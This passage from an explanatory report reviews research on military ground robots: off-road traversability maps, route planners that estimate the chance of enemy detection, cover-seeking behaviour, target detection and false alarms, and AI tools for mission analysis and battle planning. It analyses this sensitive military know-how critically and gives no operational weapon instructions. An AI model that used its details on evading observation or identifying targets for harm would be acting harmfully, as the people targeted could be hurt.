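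Δ = R_U − πR_P.

R_U is the average penalty for high scores on cells without tracks, R_P is the same penalty for cells with tracks, and π is the estimated share of all cells that belong to a drivable corridor. If π were 0.1, the method would treat one cell in ten as drivable and subtract what those cells would have added to the penalty.

A network trained only on the tracks produced a poor map of the terrain. The researchers tested it on 73 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair joined the same two points, but many vehicles had used one and few had used the other. The network scored them almost identically, with a gap of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap grew to 0.200 after the researchers added weak hints about roads, slope, sudden changes in height and how strongly the ground reflects lidar. Trails, roads and bare ground reflect lidar more strongly than water and vegetation do.

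The field trials used a Warthog robot at up to 2 metres per second on seven routes at two sites, neither of which was in the training data. A person first drove each route to set a reference distance. The full system planned its route on the overhead costmap and used a local planner to avoid obstacles, while the comparison system had only the local planner. On the four routes where both ran, the full system travelled 5.5% further than the reference distance and the comparison system travelled 13.9% further. The full system needed 2 interventions and the comparison system needed 14.

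One case shows how the overhead map produced the improvement. A long embankment hid the flat ground behind it, so the local planner drove the robot up the slope and dangerously close to a lake. The map showed the slope and the water, and the full system went around them. The map also showed quarries, which sensors on a low robot have trouble detecting.

The result is promising, but the experiment was small. Eight of the comparison system's 14 interventions happened on a single 765-metre route, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The researchers did not run the comparison system on the other three routes because they thought it unsafe near quarry edges and over long distances. The four shared routes may therefore understate the difference between the systems. The full system needed six interventions on the three routes it drove alone. Over all seven routes, it drove about 5.8 kilometres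 with eight interventions, or one every 730 metres.

Overhead maps also go out of date. On one route the robot met a heap of sand that was not on the map. It stopped, marked the spot as hard to cross, planned a new route and reached the goal with no further intervention. Software made the fourth decision in a supply run, how to respond to an obstacle, and the robot had time to stand still while it did so.

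### Guessing at unseen ground

A robot may arrive in an area without an overhead map of it. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses satellite images only during training. The researchers planned many good routes on a satellite costmap, then trained a network to recognise the directions of those routes in an ordinary camera image. Once deployed, the robot relied on its own sensors. Training on planned routes has an advantage over copying a driver, because at a fork the driver's track shows only the branch taken, while the planner can find both.

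Researchers tested an all-terrain vehicle on five courses, over 1,500 metres in total, with goals that it could not reach by driving straight or just following a trail. The vehicle needed 2 interventions with the new method, compared with 16 using only its local map, 8 with an earlier long-range method, and 6 with a network that had learned only from a driver's tracks. It finished in 326 seconds with the new method and took more than 500 with each of the others. However, the system has no memory, so it cannot recall a promising gap that has left the camera's view.

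Triest and colleagues worked on predicting the cost of ground that is closer but hidden, for example behind a bush. *How Does It Feel?* had given every unseen cell the same middling cost of 0.5. In TravSUITE, a network learns to fill in the missing cells from recordings in which the vehicle later drove on and saw what was there. The network also predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. On a cautious setting, the planner uses the average of the worst cases, which hardly changes the cost of familiar ground but makes it high for unfamiliar things.

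The trial took place in winter, on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres with vegetation and man-made obstacles. The cautious version had no collisions and needed one intervention. The same network without the cautious setting had two collisions. An older type of hand-designed costmap had one collision, and a version that did not fill in hidden ground had one collision and needed four interventions. Traffic cones, which were not in the training data, caused some of the trouble. The network without the cautious setting planned a path straight through them, while the cautious version left the trail and went round them through the grass.

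The abstract's figure of "80% fewer navigation errors" seems to come from adding collisions to interventions, which gives 5 against 1. But the paper already counts each collision as an intervention, so the fairer comparison is 4 against 1. The older costmap also needed only one intervention, and it drove faster. With one run reported for each version, the difference between the older costmap and the cautious version is a single collision. The course was at the site that supplied about 80% of the driving data, so the trial shows little about how the system would perform in unfamiliar country.

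### Vision-language-action models

A newer approach replaces the explicit costmap with a vision-language-action model, a large AI model related to those behind chatbots. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces driving commands. A soldier could tell the robot to keep to the left of the barn, and a model trained on vast numbers of pictures might recognise objects that no engineer had listed.

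These models are slow. In tests by Zhao, Guan and colleagues (*FastRoverVLA*, 2026), one model took about 0.4 seconds to produce each plan and another took more than three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels more than 15 metres. FastRoverVLA requests a new plan only occasionally and otherwise corrects the old one according to how the vehicle is actually moving. With one model, it requested a new plan for only about 5% or 6% of updates. On one set of recordings, its prediction of the vehicle's position three seconds ahead was wrong by about half a metre, compared with 0.83 metres when the model made a new plan every time.

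These tests used recordings of past drives, not a moving vehicle. The software predicted where the recorded vehicle would go next, and the recording continued whether the prediction was right or wrong, so an error could not send a vehicle off course. A check by the researchers also raises doubts about how much the camera contributed. When they replaced the pictures with plain grey images, the model's fresh plans were about as accurate as before. A version that used no pictures and only corrected the vehicle's present motion did slightly better than the full system on one of the two datasets. Real pictures reduced the error by 6.9% in a group of 14 frames with turns, but not in a smaller group from the other dataset.

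FastRoverVLA therefore reduces the computing power needed to run such models, but the study provides hardly any evidence that they recognise terrain. Most of the time, a vehicle on a trail continues much as before, so software can score well on a test made up of such moments by predicting little change.

### How close the tests come to the field

| Study | Driving | Information given to the robot | Interventions, main method | Interventions, comparisons |
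|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaman Castro and colleagues | 4,500 m, three courses | Waypoints every 50 m | 16 | 27 |
| Viswanath and colleagues | About 1,750 m, four shared routes | Goal and overhead maps | 2 | 14 |
| Sivaprakasam and colleagues | Over 1,500 m, five courses | Goal | 2 | 16, 8 and 6 |
| Triest and colleagues | 1,400 m, one course | Waypoints | 1 | 4, 2 and 1 |
| Baxter and colleagues | 24 runs of 20 to 30 seconds per planner | Full terrain model, obstacles marked | 0 | 1 |

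The rows cannot be ranked against each other because each team defined interventions differently. One counted missing a waypoint by more than four metres, and another counted a wrong turn into a dead end. Within each row, better knowledge of the terrain generally meant fewer interventions. This pattern is fairly convincing because it appears across different vehicles and methods.

The distances are short for military use. The full Texas system averaged one intervention every 876 metres on the shared routes. At that rate, a robot travelling to a platoon eight kilometres away would need help about nine times, and each time it would need a working link and a person free to drive. Some tests are even shorter. The longest scenario in *ProTrav* (2026), which includes a ramp and obstacles, covers about 125 metres. The US military research agency DARPA ran longer courses in its RACER programme.

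Safety drivers and operators make the robots look both better and worse than they are. They step in before most expected crashes, so the trials don't show which of those crashes would have happened. They also get a stuck robot moving again, usually within seconds, and the test continues, whereas at the front the first bad mistake might end the mission. In all these trials the robot could slow down, stop or take a wide detour without being shot at, so the costmaps contain no cost for delay under fire or for crossing open ground.

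Rougher ground alone can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. Majhor and Bos (2025), in *Multifractal Terrain Generation for Evaluating Autonomous Off-Road Ground Vehicles*, simulated a small robot driving 35 metres in a straight line, 20 times on each of 60 artificial landscapes. The median success rate fell by 22.5% from the smoothest group of landscapes to the middle group, and by a further 25% from there to the roughest. The robot did not steer around bad ground, so the results show how much more it would need a costmap as the terrain gets worse.

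### Craters, mines, wire, smoke and darkness

A shell crater is harder to detect than a rock of the same size. The near edge hides the bottom from a low robot, and the resulting gap in the lidar points can look like ordinary missing data. An overhead map would show an old crater, but not one made after the survey. *Terrain-Aware Local Path Planning with Global DEM Data Integration* (2026) describes a robot avoiding pits, but only in simulation.

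*Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) tested a planner with real ditches. In one trial, a ditch and a tall metal fence stood between an off-road vehicle and its goal, and in another the ditch was full of snow. The planner takes speed into account, so it can plan a jump if the vehicle can go fast enough. When the researchers set it to plan for a slow vehicle, it chose a route round the ditch. A laden supply robot would seldom be able to jump. In *AGT-CV* (2026), ruts that other vehicles had left in mud nearly overturned a Husky robot, and light and undergrowth made holes in one path hard to identify.

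Learned costmaps can't reliably account for mines, which none of the driving trials above included. A buried mine may not change the height or colour of the ground, and a robot can't learn from hitting one because the explosion destroys it. Old vehicle tracks don't show that the ground is safe either. They show that it was passable when someone drove there, but an enemy may have mined it since, perhaps because vehicles use it.

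Wire is hard to detect because a thin strand returns few lidar points and fills only a tiny part of a 40-centimetre cell. The closest test is in *Saranga* (2026), where a palm-sized flying robot with ultrasound sensors got past thin poles in 17 of 21 trials. The poles were at least 1.5 centimetres thick, much thicker than barbed wire. A ground robot with wire round its axle also can't back away as easily as a drone.

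*AF-RLIO* (2025) tested a real ground robot, a small Jackal, in dense artificial smoke that sharply cut the range of its lidar. One existing positioning method drifted by 12.8 metres, while the paper's combination of radar and lidar kept the error to 0.55 metres. The experiment measured only how accurately the robot estimated its position. Radar gives a much coarser picture of the ground than lidar, so a robot might locate itself in smoke and still be unable to tell a track from a ditch.

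Darkness seems the most manageable of these conditions because lidar supplies its own light, but that light can also reveal the robot's position. *M2P2* (2024) therefore recorded off-road driving with sensors that emit nothing, including thermal cameras and cameras that respond only to changes in brightness, and showed that a robot could use them to drive in extremely low light. Two newer collections, *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* (2026) and *MS-DOTT* (2026), add thermal recordings made by day and night. Other teams can use these recordings to train night-time costmaps, but the five driving studies in the table all relied on lidar, ordinary cameras or a map made in advance.

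## Models of route choice under enemy observation

The overhead costmap in the Texas trials described only the ground. Several research groups have written route planners that also account for the chance that an enemy will detect the robot. These planners automate the second decision in a supply run, the choice of route. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from simulation.

### Finding the quickest route

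A route planner first turns the map into a graph. Each grid cell becomes a point, or node, and each possible move to a neighbouring cell becomes a line, or edge, between two nodes. For ARGUS, a planning program from the Portuguese Military Academy, Soares and Grilo (2025) divided 30 square kilometres of an army training area into squares 25 metres wide, which gave more than 46,000 nodes. A planner can use cells of that size to choose which side of a wood to pass, but a driver or a local planner still has to steer round each tree.

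The time needed to follow an edge is

t = d / v,

where d is the distance between the two cell centres and v is the speed the vehicle can manage on that surface and slope. At 2.5 metres per second, a 25-metre step takes 10 seconds.

Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds the quickest route by searching outwards from the start. At each step, it takes the unprocessed cell with the shortest known travel time from the start, calculates the time to each neighbour through that cell, and keeps the new time if it is shorter than the old one. When it reaches the goal, it traces the route back. Theres​ult is always the quickest route on that graph, but the algorithm also searches in directions that lead away from the goal.

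A* (pronounced "A star") reduces this waste. It adds an estimate of the remaining time to the goal, such as the straight-line distance divided by the vehicle's top speed, and examines the cells with the lowest total first. As long as the estimate is never too high, A* still finds the best route. In a maze test that Soares and Grilo cite, both algorithms found a route of 38 steps, but A* examined 323 cells and Dijkstra's algorithm examined 738. A* took slightly longer, 0.35 milliseconds against 0.30, probably because the maze was so small that the extra arithmetic took more time than A* saved by examining fewer cells.

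When the map changes during a mission, for example because a scout reports a new crater, the D* Lite algorithm repairs the route without starting the search again. It stores the cost of reaching the goal from each cell it has examined. If moving between two cells becomes slower or impossible, it corrects the stored costs that depend on that move, but only where they could affect the robot's best route. A small change therefore usually takes much less computation than a new search.

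### Adding the enemy

ARGUS gives each cell a risk as well as a travel time. It starts with a curve for the chance that an observer at distance d detects the robot:

P(d) = 1, if d is at most φR

P(d) = [1 − ((d − φR) / (R − φR))²]^p, if d is between φR and R

P(d) = 0, if d is R or more.

R is the greatest distance at which the observer can detect anything, φ is the fraction of that distance within which detection is certain, and p sets how quickly the chance of detection falls with distance beyond that. With R at 1,000 metres, φ at 0.2 and p at 1, detection is certain within 200 metres and 75% likely at 600 metres. Raising p to 2 lowers the chance at 600 metres to 56%.

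The curve imitates radar, and distance is the only aspect of the robot's position that affects it. The curve therefore gives a robot behind a hill the same risk as one in the open at the same distance. Soares and Grilo leave blocked lines of sight to future work, although their companion paper on the program's search algorithm lists "terrain masking" among the factors in the risk values.

The program seldom has an observer's exact position. It uses a map from intelligence staff that gives the chance of finding each observer in each cell, and averages the detection curve over those cells. If an observer is equally likely to be on a ridge, where the chance of detecting the robot would be 40%, or in a village too far away to see it, the average chance of detection is 20%.

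With several observers, ARGUS calculates the chance that all of them miss the robot and subtracts it from 1:

P_det = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Two observers with chances of 20% and 10% give 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The program then multiplies detection by consequence:

risk = P_det × I.

A consequence I of 0.5 could mean that a robot survives half of its detections. ARGUS also allows I to represent the mission's sensitivity. This is harder to justify because the result is then no longer a probability, but the next step uses it as one.

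To survive the whole route, the robot has to survive every cell, so the program multiplies the survival chances:

survival = (1 − risk₁)(1 − risk₂)(1 − risk₃)…

Dijkstra's algorithm and A* add weights along a route and cannot multiply the chances of surviving each cell. ARGUS therefore gives each cell a weight of −log(1 − risk), which is zero for a safe cell and rises steeply as the risk approaches 1. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the route with the lowest total weight also has the highest chance of survival.

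### Two routes and a time limit

Suppose a robot crosses 25-metre cells at 2.5 metres per second, and the consequence is 1, so any detection counts as a loss. It has two possible routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 40 | 80 |
| Detection probability per cell | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Length | 1 km | 2 km |
| Time | 400 s | 800 s |
| Total log cost | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Chance of passing unseen | 0.98⁴⁰, about 45% | 0.995⁸⁰, about 67% |

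With no time limit, the software picks B. If an officer sets a limit of 600 seconds, B is too slow and the software has to pick A. The officer has therefore chosen the route, perhaps without seeing either one on a map. Even if the limit was set for a reason unrelated to the enemy, such as the time of sunrise, it cuts the chance of getting through unseen by about 22 percentage points.

### What ARGUS does with a commander's limits

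ARGUS has three planning modes. The balanced mode adds travel time and log cost, with a weight that sets their relative importance. "Fast within risk" finds the quickest route on which no cell exceeds a set risk. "Safe within time" finds the safest route that meets a deadline. Soares and Grilo ran all three on the same long journey, for a formation 300 metres wide.

| Mode | Setting chosen by a person | Distance | Time | Reported survival |
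|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Safety only | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |
| Balanced | Speed only | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| Fast within risk | At most 0.15 per cell | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |
| Fast within risk | At most 0.50 per cell | 6.62 km | 24 min 3 s | 0.04% |
| Safe within time | 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Safe within time | 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |

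The last two rows repeat the two-route example on a real map. Ten more minutes let the software avoid a dangerous central corridor, and reported survival rose fivefold. The fourth row shows a weakness of limiting the risk in each cell, since a route can stay under the limit in every cell and still leave almost no chance of survival overall.

The survival percentages do not follow from the paper's own equations. The safest route has a total log cost of 20.28, which the formula converts to a survival chance of less than two in a billion. Matching the published percentages requires dividing each total by 20 first, a step the equations don't include. That division doesn't change the order of the routes, so the ranking still holds, but 36% can't be read as a forecast that about one robot in three would arrive. The percentages are also doubtful because ARGUS gives each cell the worst risk found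 within a radius set by the formation's width, which makes sense for a convoy but is probably too pessimistic for a single robot.

The program can also repair a route when new threats appear, by recalculating only the stretch near them. In the test with a 30-minute limit, new threats cut the old route's reported survival to 1.5%. The repair raised it to 5.3%, but the new route took 45 minutes. A commander decides how much time a repair may add, which again limits how much the software can improve survival.

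The deadline makes the search much harder. The safest way to reach a cell may leave too little time for the rest of the journey, so the software must store several partial routes to each cell, some safer and some faster, and their number can become very large. The Portuguese algorithm, APULSE, discards a partial route if the quickest way to finish it would miss the deadline, or if the safest way to finish it would be riskier than a complete route already found. It also divides the mission into short time slots and keeps only the safest partial route that reaches each cell in each slot.

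Soares and Grilo (2025) tested the APULSE algorithm on a laptop against three others. On the largest problem, with deadlines 10% to 50% longer than the minimum journey time, APULSE took 1.2 to 21.6 seconds. One of the others took 45 to 60 seconds, and the remaining two did not finish within ten minutes. With a deadline of twice the minimum, however, APULSE and the fastest of the others both took about 50 seconds. On a medium-sized problem, two of the others were faster than APULSE once the deadline was 50% longer than the minimum. APULSE found the best route in 25 of 26 cases, and in the other its route was 0.0025% worse than the best. Answers in under a minute would let an officer try several deadlines and compare the routes before giving the order.

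These timings measure only the algorithm's speed and would be the same if the risk map were wrong. The Portuguese Army's ARTEX 25 exercise didn't test the risk map either. The team exported a route from ARGUS as a standard waypoint file and opened it in the control software of the Vigilant, a remotely operated surveillance robot. The file loaded correctly, which is useful because planning programs and robots often come from different makers. But the paper doesn't report that a robot drove the route or that soldiers tried to spot one on it.

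### Are the risks in neighbouring cells independent?

Multiplying the survival chances for each cell on a route assumes that the danger in one cell is independent of the danger in the others. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) shows when that assumption is reasonable for collisions, where the formula is the same. Falling rocks come and go much faster than a robot moves, so the danger at one point is nearly independent of the danger at the next. The assumption does not hold for a pillar in an unknown but fixed position, because the danger at each point depends on where that same pillar stands.

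A sentry who glances at a track now and then is like the falling rocks, because the robot faces a separate risk at each step. If the uncertainty is whether a sentry is on the ridge, the case is more like the pillar. Suppose the 0.02 on Route A means a 2% chance that someone is on the ridge with a clear view of the entire route. The robot then has a 98% chance of passing unseen, because it faces one risk for the whole route instead of forty separate ones.

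Whether the cells are independent can change which route is best. A third route, 5 kilometres long, might have 200 cells with a detection risk of 0.005 each. If the cells are independent, the robot has a 37% chance of passing unseen, which is worse than on Route A. If the risk on each route comes from a single observer who may not be there, the chance on the long route is 99.5%, which is better than on Route A. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that common shortcuts for estimating collision risk, including this kind of multiplication, can be wrong by "many multiples" even in simple examples. They recommend simulating the journey many times and counting the failures, which takes more computing but doesn't assume independence.

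Cell size causes a related problem. The ARGUS detection curve gives the same probability at a given distance however large the cells are. If an engineer halves the cells to 12.5 metres, each route has twice as many, and the robot's chance of passing unseen falls from 45% to 20% on Route A and from 67% to 45% on Route B, even though the ground and the enemy are the same. Paiola and colleagues point out that as the steps get smaller, every path appears to end in certain collision. Stating the risk per second of exposure would mostly fix this. It would also fix another fault, which is that ARGUS counts the risk in each cell only once, so a robot that crawls through a cell in full view is given the same risk as one that drives straight across.

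### Guessing where the observers are

The accuracy of the risk map depends on the guesses about the enemy that go into it, and estimating enemy positions is a separate problem. A planner can still account for how uncertain those guesses are. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (Pilipovsky, 2026) measured the value of doing so in a simulated comparison dating from October 2026. Pilipovsky works for the research centre of RTX, an American arms and aerospace company.

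The simulated robot had to travel between opposite corners of a square, with a suspected threat near the middle. The software estimated a 95% chance that the threat existed but had only a rough estimate of its position, represented by a long, narrow ellipse lying across the direct route. The first planner avoided only the estimated position, at the centre of the ellipse. The second avoided the whole region that had a 95% chance of containing the threat. The third did the same but also steered the robot towards areas where unseen threats were unlikely. Pilipovsky had made unseen threats more than 20 times as dense in the left half of the square as in the right.

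| Planner | Chance of a threat in the route corridor | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the estimated position | 37.99% | 0.0214 |
| Avoids the whole confidence region | 7.27% | 0.4516 |
| Also counts threats nobody has detected | 3.64% | 0.7366 |

Most of the improvement came from treating the enemy's position as a region instead of a point. A marker on a commander's map can easily hide that distinction. The safer routes required more control effort, a measure of accelerating and turning. It was about 21 times higher for the second planner than for the first, and 63% higher for the third than for the second, an increase the paper describes as "slightly more" effort.

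The percentages give the chance that a threat lies in a strip of ground along the route, but an observer outside that strip might still see the robot. The third planner does best on the quantity it was designed to reduce, and that quantity was calculated from the same threat estimates used to plan the route. If those estimates were wrong, the planner's advantage could disappear.

One remedy is to search the route before driving it. In another of Pilipovsky's simulations, three aircraft searched the route while the ground robot waited 31 seconds for the estimated risk to fall below 5%. The robot then drove for 10 seconds. Software gave the signal to go, but the researcher had set the 5% threshold. A stricter threshold would have meant a longer wait.

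### Learning to use cover

*EnCoMP* (Hossain, Faridee and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot trained to look for cover by itself. The researchers recorded about six hours of lidar data while steering a robot through fields, woods and built-up areas. Their software marked large, dense objects as cover and estimated which places a possible threat could see. A learning algorithm then scored the recorded movements, adding points for using cover and getting closer to the goal, and subtracting points for exposure and collisions.

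The team tested the system on a Jackal, the same type of small robot as in the smoke experiment, at three kinds of outdoor site. The robot reached the goal in 91% to 95% of runs and spent 10.5% to 14.5% of the time in a threat's line of sight. The group's previous system, CoverNav, succeeded in 81% to 85% of runs and was exposed for 22.5% to 27.5% of the time. This is better evidence than a simulation, and unlike ARGUS, the system accounts for what a wall or a tree can hide. But the routes averaged only 11 to 12.5 metres, some sites may have had as few as ten runs, and the method assumes that the surroundings don't change during the drive.

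In *HAVEN*, Chauhan, Conover and Bera (2025) simulated a harder problem, with enemies who moved around a 20-metre square. Their planner remembers the last few moments, so an enemy who has just gone out of view still affects its choices. It reached the goal in 97% of runs. Without the memory, it succeeded in 90% and spent about three quarters more time in enemy view. EnCoMP succeeded in only 42% of runs in the same simulation, which differed greatly from the outdoor sites.

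Even these enemies moved at random, whereas real ones go where they expect a robot to be. A planner that always takes the best-scoring route is predictable, and an enemy with a similar map could work out the route and watch it. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the opponent can move its sensors in response. It is a theoretical study of vehicles in uncertain currents, and nobody has yet shown that its results work for ground robots.

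### Drones overhead

Nearly all of these models assume that the enemy observes from ground level. Chauhan and colleagues model the environment in two dimensions and acknowledge that their method may fail when an enemy can see over obstacles, as a drone can. A wall that hides a robot from a trench does not hide it from a camera directly above, although a thick tree canopy might.

Drones could also change which route is best. Suppose they add a 1% chance of detection in every cell of the two-route example, regardless of cover. The chance of passing unseen falls to about 30% on both routes, because Route B's extra kilometre gives the drones twice as many chances to find the robot. The 1% figure is invented, but if the true figure were any higher, the short route would be safer even with no deadline.

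## Experiments on assessing the enemy and choosing courses of action

ARGUS and the other route planners start from a map of where the enemy might be, which someone has to draw first. In its 1997 wish list, the US Army wanted the machine both to draw this map and to develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for a mission that set out who does what, where and when.

Assessing an enemy takes four steps, which are often conflated in claims about combat robots. If a robot's thermal camera picks up a warm patch in a tree line, detection means noticing that an object is there. Identification means working out that it is an enemy supply truck and not a farmer's tractor. Inferring dispositions means concluding, from the truck and a few other sightings, that an infantry company is probably dug in behind the trees. Inferring intent means judging whether that company is about to attack or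 leave.

Errors in each step carry over to the next. If software got each step right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time.

### Detecting and identifying objects

A typical detector is a neural network trained on thousands of pictures in which people drew boxes around the objects of interest. Given a new picture, it draws its own boxes and gives each one a label and a confidence score. An engineer sets a confidence threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

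Identification uses the same kind of network with finer labels, and it needs a clearer picture. A few dozen pixels may be enough to tell a vehicle from a bush but not one armoured vehicle from another. Even a clear picture may not show which side a vehicle belongs to, because Russian and Ukrainian units both drive Soviet-designed vehicles. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, suggested connecting robots to the system through which friendly soldiers already report their positions. That would help a robot recognise its own side, but it wouldn't show whether an unknown person is hostile.

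The detection rates that Hinton cites are for vehicles and date from 2023 or earlier. Armies have a reason not to publish such figures for the systems they use, because an enemy could learn from them how to hide. Companies are more open about speed. According to a Reuters report carried by CTech, Landship, which developed the P60's self-driving software, said in a white paper that its technology can rapidly identify targets in satellite images. This claim doesn't show how often the technology identifies targets correctly.

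People are harder to find than vehicles. Young and Kott, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, listed several ways of spotting people with cameras and said the main remaining problem was achieving an acceptable chance of detection with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate is harder than it sounds because targets are rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

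Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. It examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

About two alarms in three are false, even though the detector classifies 98% of the objects correctly. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and 18 false ones. An alarm's reliability therefore depends on where the robot is as well as on its software. On a supply route, for example, a robot passes far more stumps, sheep and wrecks than enemy soldiers.

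Requiring two alarms before reporting an object would leave about 9 true alarms and 0.4 false ones if the errors were independent. But a burnt-out car that looks like an armoured vehicle in one frame will look like one in the next, so a view from another angle or another type of sensor helps much more than a second frame from the same camera.

If an armed robot raises 20 false alarms, somebody has to decide not to shoot each of those 20 objects, whereas the same errors on a cargo robot might mean 20 unnecessary stops.

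### Decoys, camouflage and people out of the fight

The 2% false-alarm rate in the example applies only if nobody has made the other objects look like targets. If the enemy added 50 dummy vehicles that fooled the detector 80% of the time, there would be 40 more false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven would be real. Camouflage can lower the 95% detection rate, and a detector trained on pictures of uncovered vehicles may do much worse when vehicles are covered with nets and branches.

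Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* that the Pentagon has asked industry for AI-generated "personalities" that would make decoy phones mimic real people and fool enemy AI. There are no results yet, but the request suggests that the Pentagon expects its opponents to use AI to look for troops.

A detector can correctly label someone as a person without showing whether they are a civilian or a fighter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, point out that fighters in insurgencies often wear no uniform and may include children or elderly people. Wounded and surrendering soldiers present the opposite problem, since they still wear the uniform that the software has learned to recognise. A man lying still in a ditch may be dead, unconscious or taking aim. Raised hands are a useful cue, but a soldier with a broken arm may be unable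 to raise them, and a soldier can surrender in the time it takes a robot to turn its camera. If the people who label the test pictures mark every enemy uniform as a target, flagging a surrendering soldier will count as a success.

### Inferring where the enemy is

Pilipovsky's simulated aircraft searched a route before a ground robot drove it, and a program estimated where threats were from partial sightings. For each possible threat the cameras picked up, the program stored the probability that it existed and a range of places where it could be. One camera picture gives a direction but no distance, so the program needed views from other angles to narrow down the position. A new sighting could be a known threat, a new one or a false alarm, so the program weighted each possibility by its probability.

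The program represents threats that nobody has seen as an expected number in each part of the map. An empty picture reduces that number but not to zero, because the camera can miss things. If a camera detects a threat in its view with probability p, a look that finds nothing changes the expected number of unseen threats, λ, to

λ′ = (1 − p)λ,

and the chance that the area is empty is e^(−λ′).

If the expected number of threats in a small wood is 0.5, there is a 61% chance that the wood is empty. If a camera that detects 80% of threats then finds none, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance that the wood is empty rises to 90%. A second look that found nothing would raise it to 98%, but only if it had an independent chance of finding what the first one missed, which it would not have with a mortar hidden in a cellar.

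These calculations also treat the threats as independent, which suits scattered hazards better than an army, whose units deploy in patterns. An intelligence officer who has found three vehicles of a platoon will look for the fourth, and may guess from the tracks between positions where the headquarters is. Pilipovsky's program maps where danger may lie, which is what a route planner needs, but it does not work out which unit is there, what it consists of or who commands it. These are a large part of what soldiers mean by enemy dispositions.

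### Inferring intent

Cameras can't show what an enemy intends, so software has to infer it from movements, reports and knowledge of how the enemy usually behaves. Language models are an obvious candidate because much of this material is text. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage of American military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Mission analysis covers more than the enemy's intentions, but it requires the same kind of judgement.

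The test has ten invented crises. Each comes with 10 to 12 documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of enemy units, orders and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures contradict each other. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs the models had to produce. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them.

Across the models, the pass rate was 58% when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer something no document stated. In a scenario about Cuba, for instance, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities and elsewhere recommended releasing evidence of killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's control.

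About 60% of the failures were omissions, which an officer checking the brief for errors would probably miss because there is no wrong sentence to find. The models also made between three and five mistakes per brief that the experts had flagged in advance, many of which involved treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, the models made 44% of the flagged mistakes, which is serious because later planning builds on those facts. The models also did badly (31%) at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, which a staff must know to decide where to send scouts.

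Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more, so nobody knows what a good staff would score. Another language model graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority of a panel of four trained planners on 78% of verdicts, and the planners agreed only moderately with each other. Raising the models' reasoning effort changed their scores by at most 0.08, sometimes downwards, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so extra computing is not an obvious way to improve them.

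### How software produces a course of action

Planning software generates, scores and ranks options. A conventional program generates options by combining units, tasks and times, and rejects any combination that breaks a rule, such as one that sends out an aircraft without enough fuel to return. A language model writes options after reading the order, the available forces and extracts from military doctrine. A simulator can score each option by playing it out, or a person or another program can mark it against a checklist. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed AI wargames for scoring.

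Ranking then needs a formula, for example

score = chance of success (in %) − w × vehicles lost.

Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and would lose four vehicles, while plan B has a 70% chance and would lose one. If w, the number of points subtracted for each vehicle lost, is 2, plan A scores higher, 72 to 68, but if w is 5, plan B does, 65 to 60. Whoever chooses w therefore determines which plan ranks first, much as the officer's deadline determined the route in ARGUS.

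COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, was an early language-model planner. Goecks (2024) describes how a commander enters the mission as text and images, receives options within seconds, and asks for changes before approving one. In a test using a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, the program competed with a human expert and with software that had learned by trial and error. Planning is easier in a game than in real combat because the rules fix exactly what every unit can do.

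After the game experiments, soldiers used COA-GPT in a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders could show the software what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. The Army still calls the tool experimental. In its announcement, the Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds but does not report how good the plans were.

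### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series, software teams build planning tools and military staff try them on simulated problems, mostly about aircraft. After the first experiment, in summer 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

The second experiment asked for detailed plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But Major General Robert Claude said not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he expected a person would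 have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". The teams had only two weeks to write the AI software.

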